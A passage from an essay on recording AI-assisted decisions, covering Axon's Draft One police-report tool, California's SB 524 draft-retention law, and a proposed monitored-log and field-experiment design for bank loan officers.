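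How an employer monitors people still affects how they feel about it. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. A log that records one decision and its reason is less invasive than software that also records every keystroke. Recording the 11 minutes that the officer spent on the file falls somewhere in between, and it may lead him to keep the next file open longer than he needs to so that he looks thorough.

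### The police reports that kept no draft

The clearest example of an organisation avoiding a record comes from American policing. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that he has reviewed it and pastes the text into his department's records.

In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Draft One saved neither the AI's draft nor any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the police officer closed the window. The audit log showed that he had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words he had written. If a report described a threatening gesture, nobody could check whether the police officer had seen it or the AI had inferred it from the sound. A log for entry 5 would have the same gap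 if it kept the officer's decision but deleted the AI's recommendation.

Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to keep the AI's original draft. One of its product managers said publicly that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors, and that customers would not have to worry about extra copies of the draft. Another Axon executive compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects police officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and the AI, so the AI's version should count as a separate record.

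EFF has the better argument. Axon's point about extra copies resembles the case for recording less, but deleting the draft does little to protect the privacy of the people it describes, because the police keep the final report and often the recording as well. Deletion also removes evidence that a defendant may need to challenge the report.

The case shows that fear of disclosure can determine what a log contains before anyone reviews it. It does not show how individual police officers behave. Some might edit more carefully if they knew a defence lawyer could compare the two versions, while others might stop using the program.

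California's Senate Bill 524 requires police departments to keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as they keep the report, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The report must also disclose the use of AI and carry a signature confirming that the facts are correct. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, explains that the law applies when AI drafts a report from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from a police officer's dictation. The governor approved the bill on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

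The head of the California Public Defenders Association supported the bill because "too often, police narratives become the default truth", according to a California State Senate press release. The law also protects police officers by not treating the AI's draft as an officer's own statement. A defence lawyer can point out what the officer changed but cannot present the AI's mistakes as the officer's testimony.

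When the bill became law, EFF wrote that police departments would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using Draft One unless Axon changed it. Axon did change it, and its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default, so a Californian department has to switch it on. A second setting deletes drafts when their source recordings expire, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they have to keep reports for longer.

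A court that has the original draft and the final report can see everything the police officer changed, though not in what order. Draft One does not save the notes the officer types or dictates before the AI writes the draft. If the draft contains a false detail, the record may not show whether it came from the AI or from those notes.

Axon also offers departments two ways to make police officers read the drafts. The program can insert absurd errors, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Neither proves that the officer reviewed the draft carefully, because someone who skims it will notice the squirrels but may miss a wrong street name, and the program counts moving words around as a change.

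Police departments elsewhere are still deciding whether to use the program, as Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reported from Michigan in October. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, went further than California by refusing to accept any police report written with AI, according to EFF. This avoids the question of who wrote what, but it gives officers a reason to hide that they used AI.

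### Limiting how the bank uses the log

The bank can try to keep the benefits of recording while reducing the officers' fear of it. The most direct way is to limit how managers use the log for discipline. For example, the bank could promise not to use it for pay, rankings or dismissal unless someone has falsified an entry or deliberately broken a rule. Replacing officers' names in the log with codes such as R-17 makes that promise easier to keep, though colleagues may still work out which officer each code refers to.

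Such a limit would also prevent unfair conclusions from small numbers. Suppose 12 equally good officers each override the AI 20 times a year, and each resulting loan has a 10% chance of default. There is an 82% chance that at least one officer will have four or more defaults, at least twice the average. If managers punish that officer, the others will learn to stop overriding the AI.

Managers could at first see only aggregated results, such as a branch's override and default rates, and see individual entries after perhaps three months. The delay would stop a manager from questioning an officer about every override the same afternoon. Auditors and applicants should not have to wait, because an applicant could lose her chance to contest a refusal.

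Officers also need to know what the bank records and who can read it. A New York law passed in 2021 requires employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, and DMEC's *Weighing In on Electronic Performance Monitoring* cites the law in its advice to employers. Notice is easy to give and makes monitoring more transparent, but the 2022 meta-analysis suggests that it won't remove the stress.

Aviation goes further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before it shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use these reports to punish pilots, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also avoid a penalty under certain conditions, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source.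 A banking industry association could run a similar service for officers who realise that they approved a batch of refusals without reading them.

The FAA's rule on flight data is an even closer comparison, because airlines collect these data automatically. In approved programmes, airlines analyse recordings of routine flights to find risky habits, such as approaching the runway too fast. The FAA does not use the data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A judgment log could follow the same rule, and the bank could study overrides to improve its training and its credit model.

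Aviation is only a partial model, however. Flight data programmes exist mainly for learning, whereas a judgment log also has to help applicants and courts hold the bank to account. The protection should therefore limit what the employer can do to the officer, without limiting what the applicant can find out about her refusal. A bank's promise doesn't bind a court that orders disclosure. The FAA's protections are credible because the regulator has given up some uses of the data, and bank officers would need a similar commitment from their own regulator.

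The people in Wilkins's experiment changed their behaviour because they expected an interview, without any threat to their jobs. Officers may become careless if the log can't be used against them, so the bank could try the same approach by asking them to explain some of their decisions to a colleague who has no power over their pay.

### A trial at several banks

A field experiment could show whether this works. The banks would record every decision as usual, since they need the log for other reasons, but would assign branches at random to three arrangements:

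| Group | Who reads individual entries | What officers expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Nobody, unless there is a complaint or legal demand | A record, but no routine questions |
| Review without discipline | An experienced lender from another branch, who reads a random 5% | To explain how they decided |
| Review by managers | The branch manager, who can use the log in appraisals | Consequences for pay or promotion |

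As in an auditor's test, the researchers would occasionally plant a wrong recommendation, either to refuse a good applicant or to approve a bad one. They would count how often officers caught these errors and how often they overrode correct recommendations, since an officer who overrode every recommendation would catch every error.

If officers caught more errors in the group with review but no discipline than in the group with the sealed log, that would mean having to explain decisions improves judgment. If they caught fewer when managers could use the log in appraisals, that would mean fear of blame does harm. The researchers could check whether officers were avoiding the log by comparing it with the printing company's record to find decisions nobody entered. They should also measure officers' stress and how many leave.

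If officers caught 50% of the planted errors in one group and 60% in another, the researchers would need about 390 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each officer received 20 over a year, and some were consistently better at catching them, the trial would need roughly 40 officers in each group. It would need more if officers in the same branch behaved alike. The trial should run for at least a year because, as Wilkins points out, nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

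California's law allows an easier but weaker test. Researchers could check final police reports from before and after the law against body-camera recordings and count the errors. Comparing the results with those from departments in states without such a law would help separate the effect of keeping the AI's drafts from improvements in the AI. Researchers cannot compare how much officers edited the drafts in the two periods, because the earlier drafts no longer exist.
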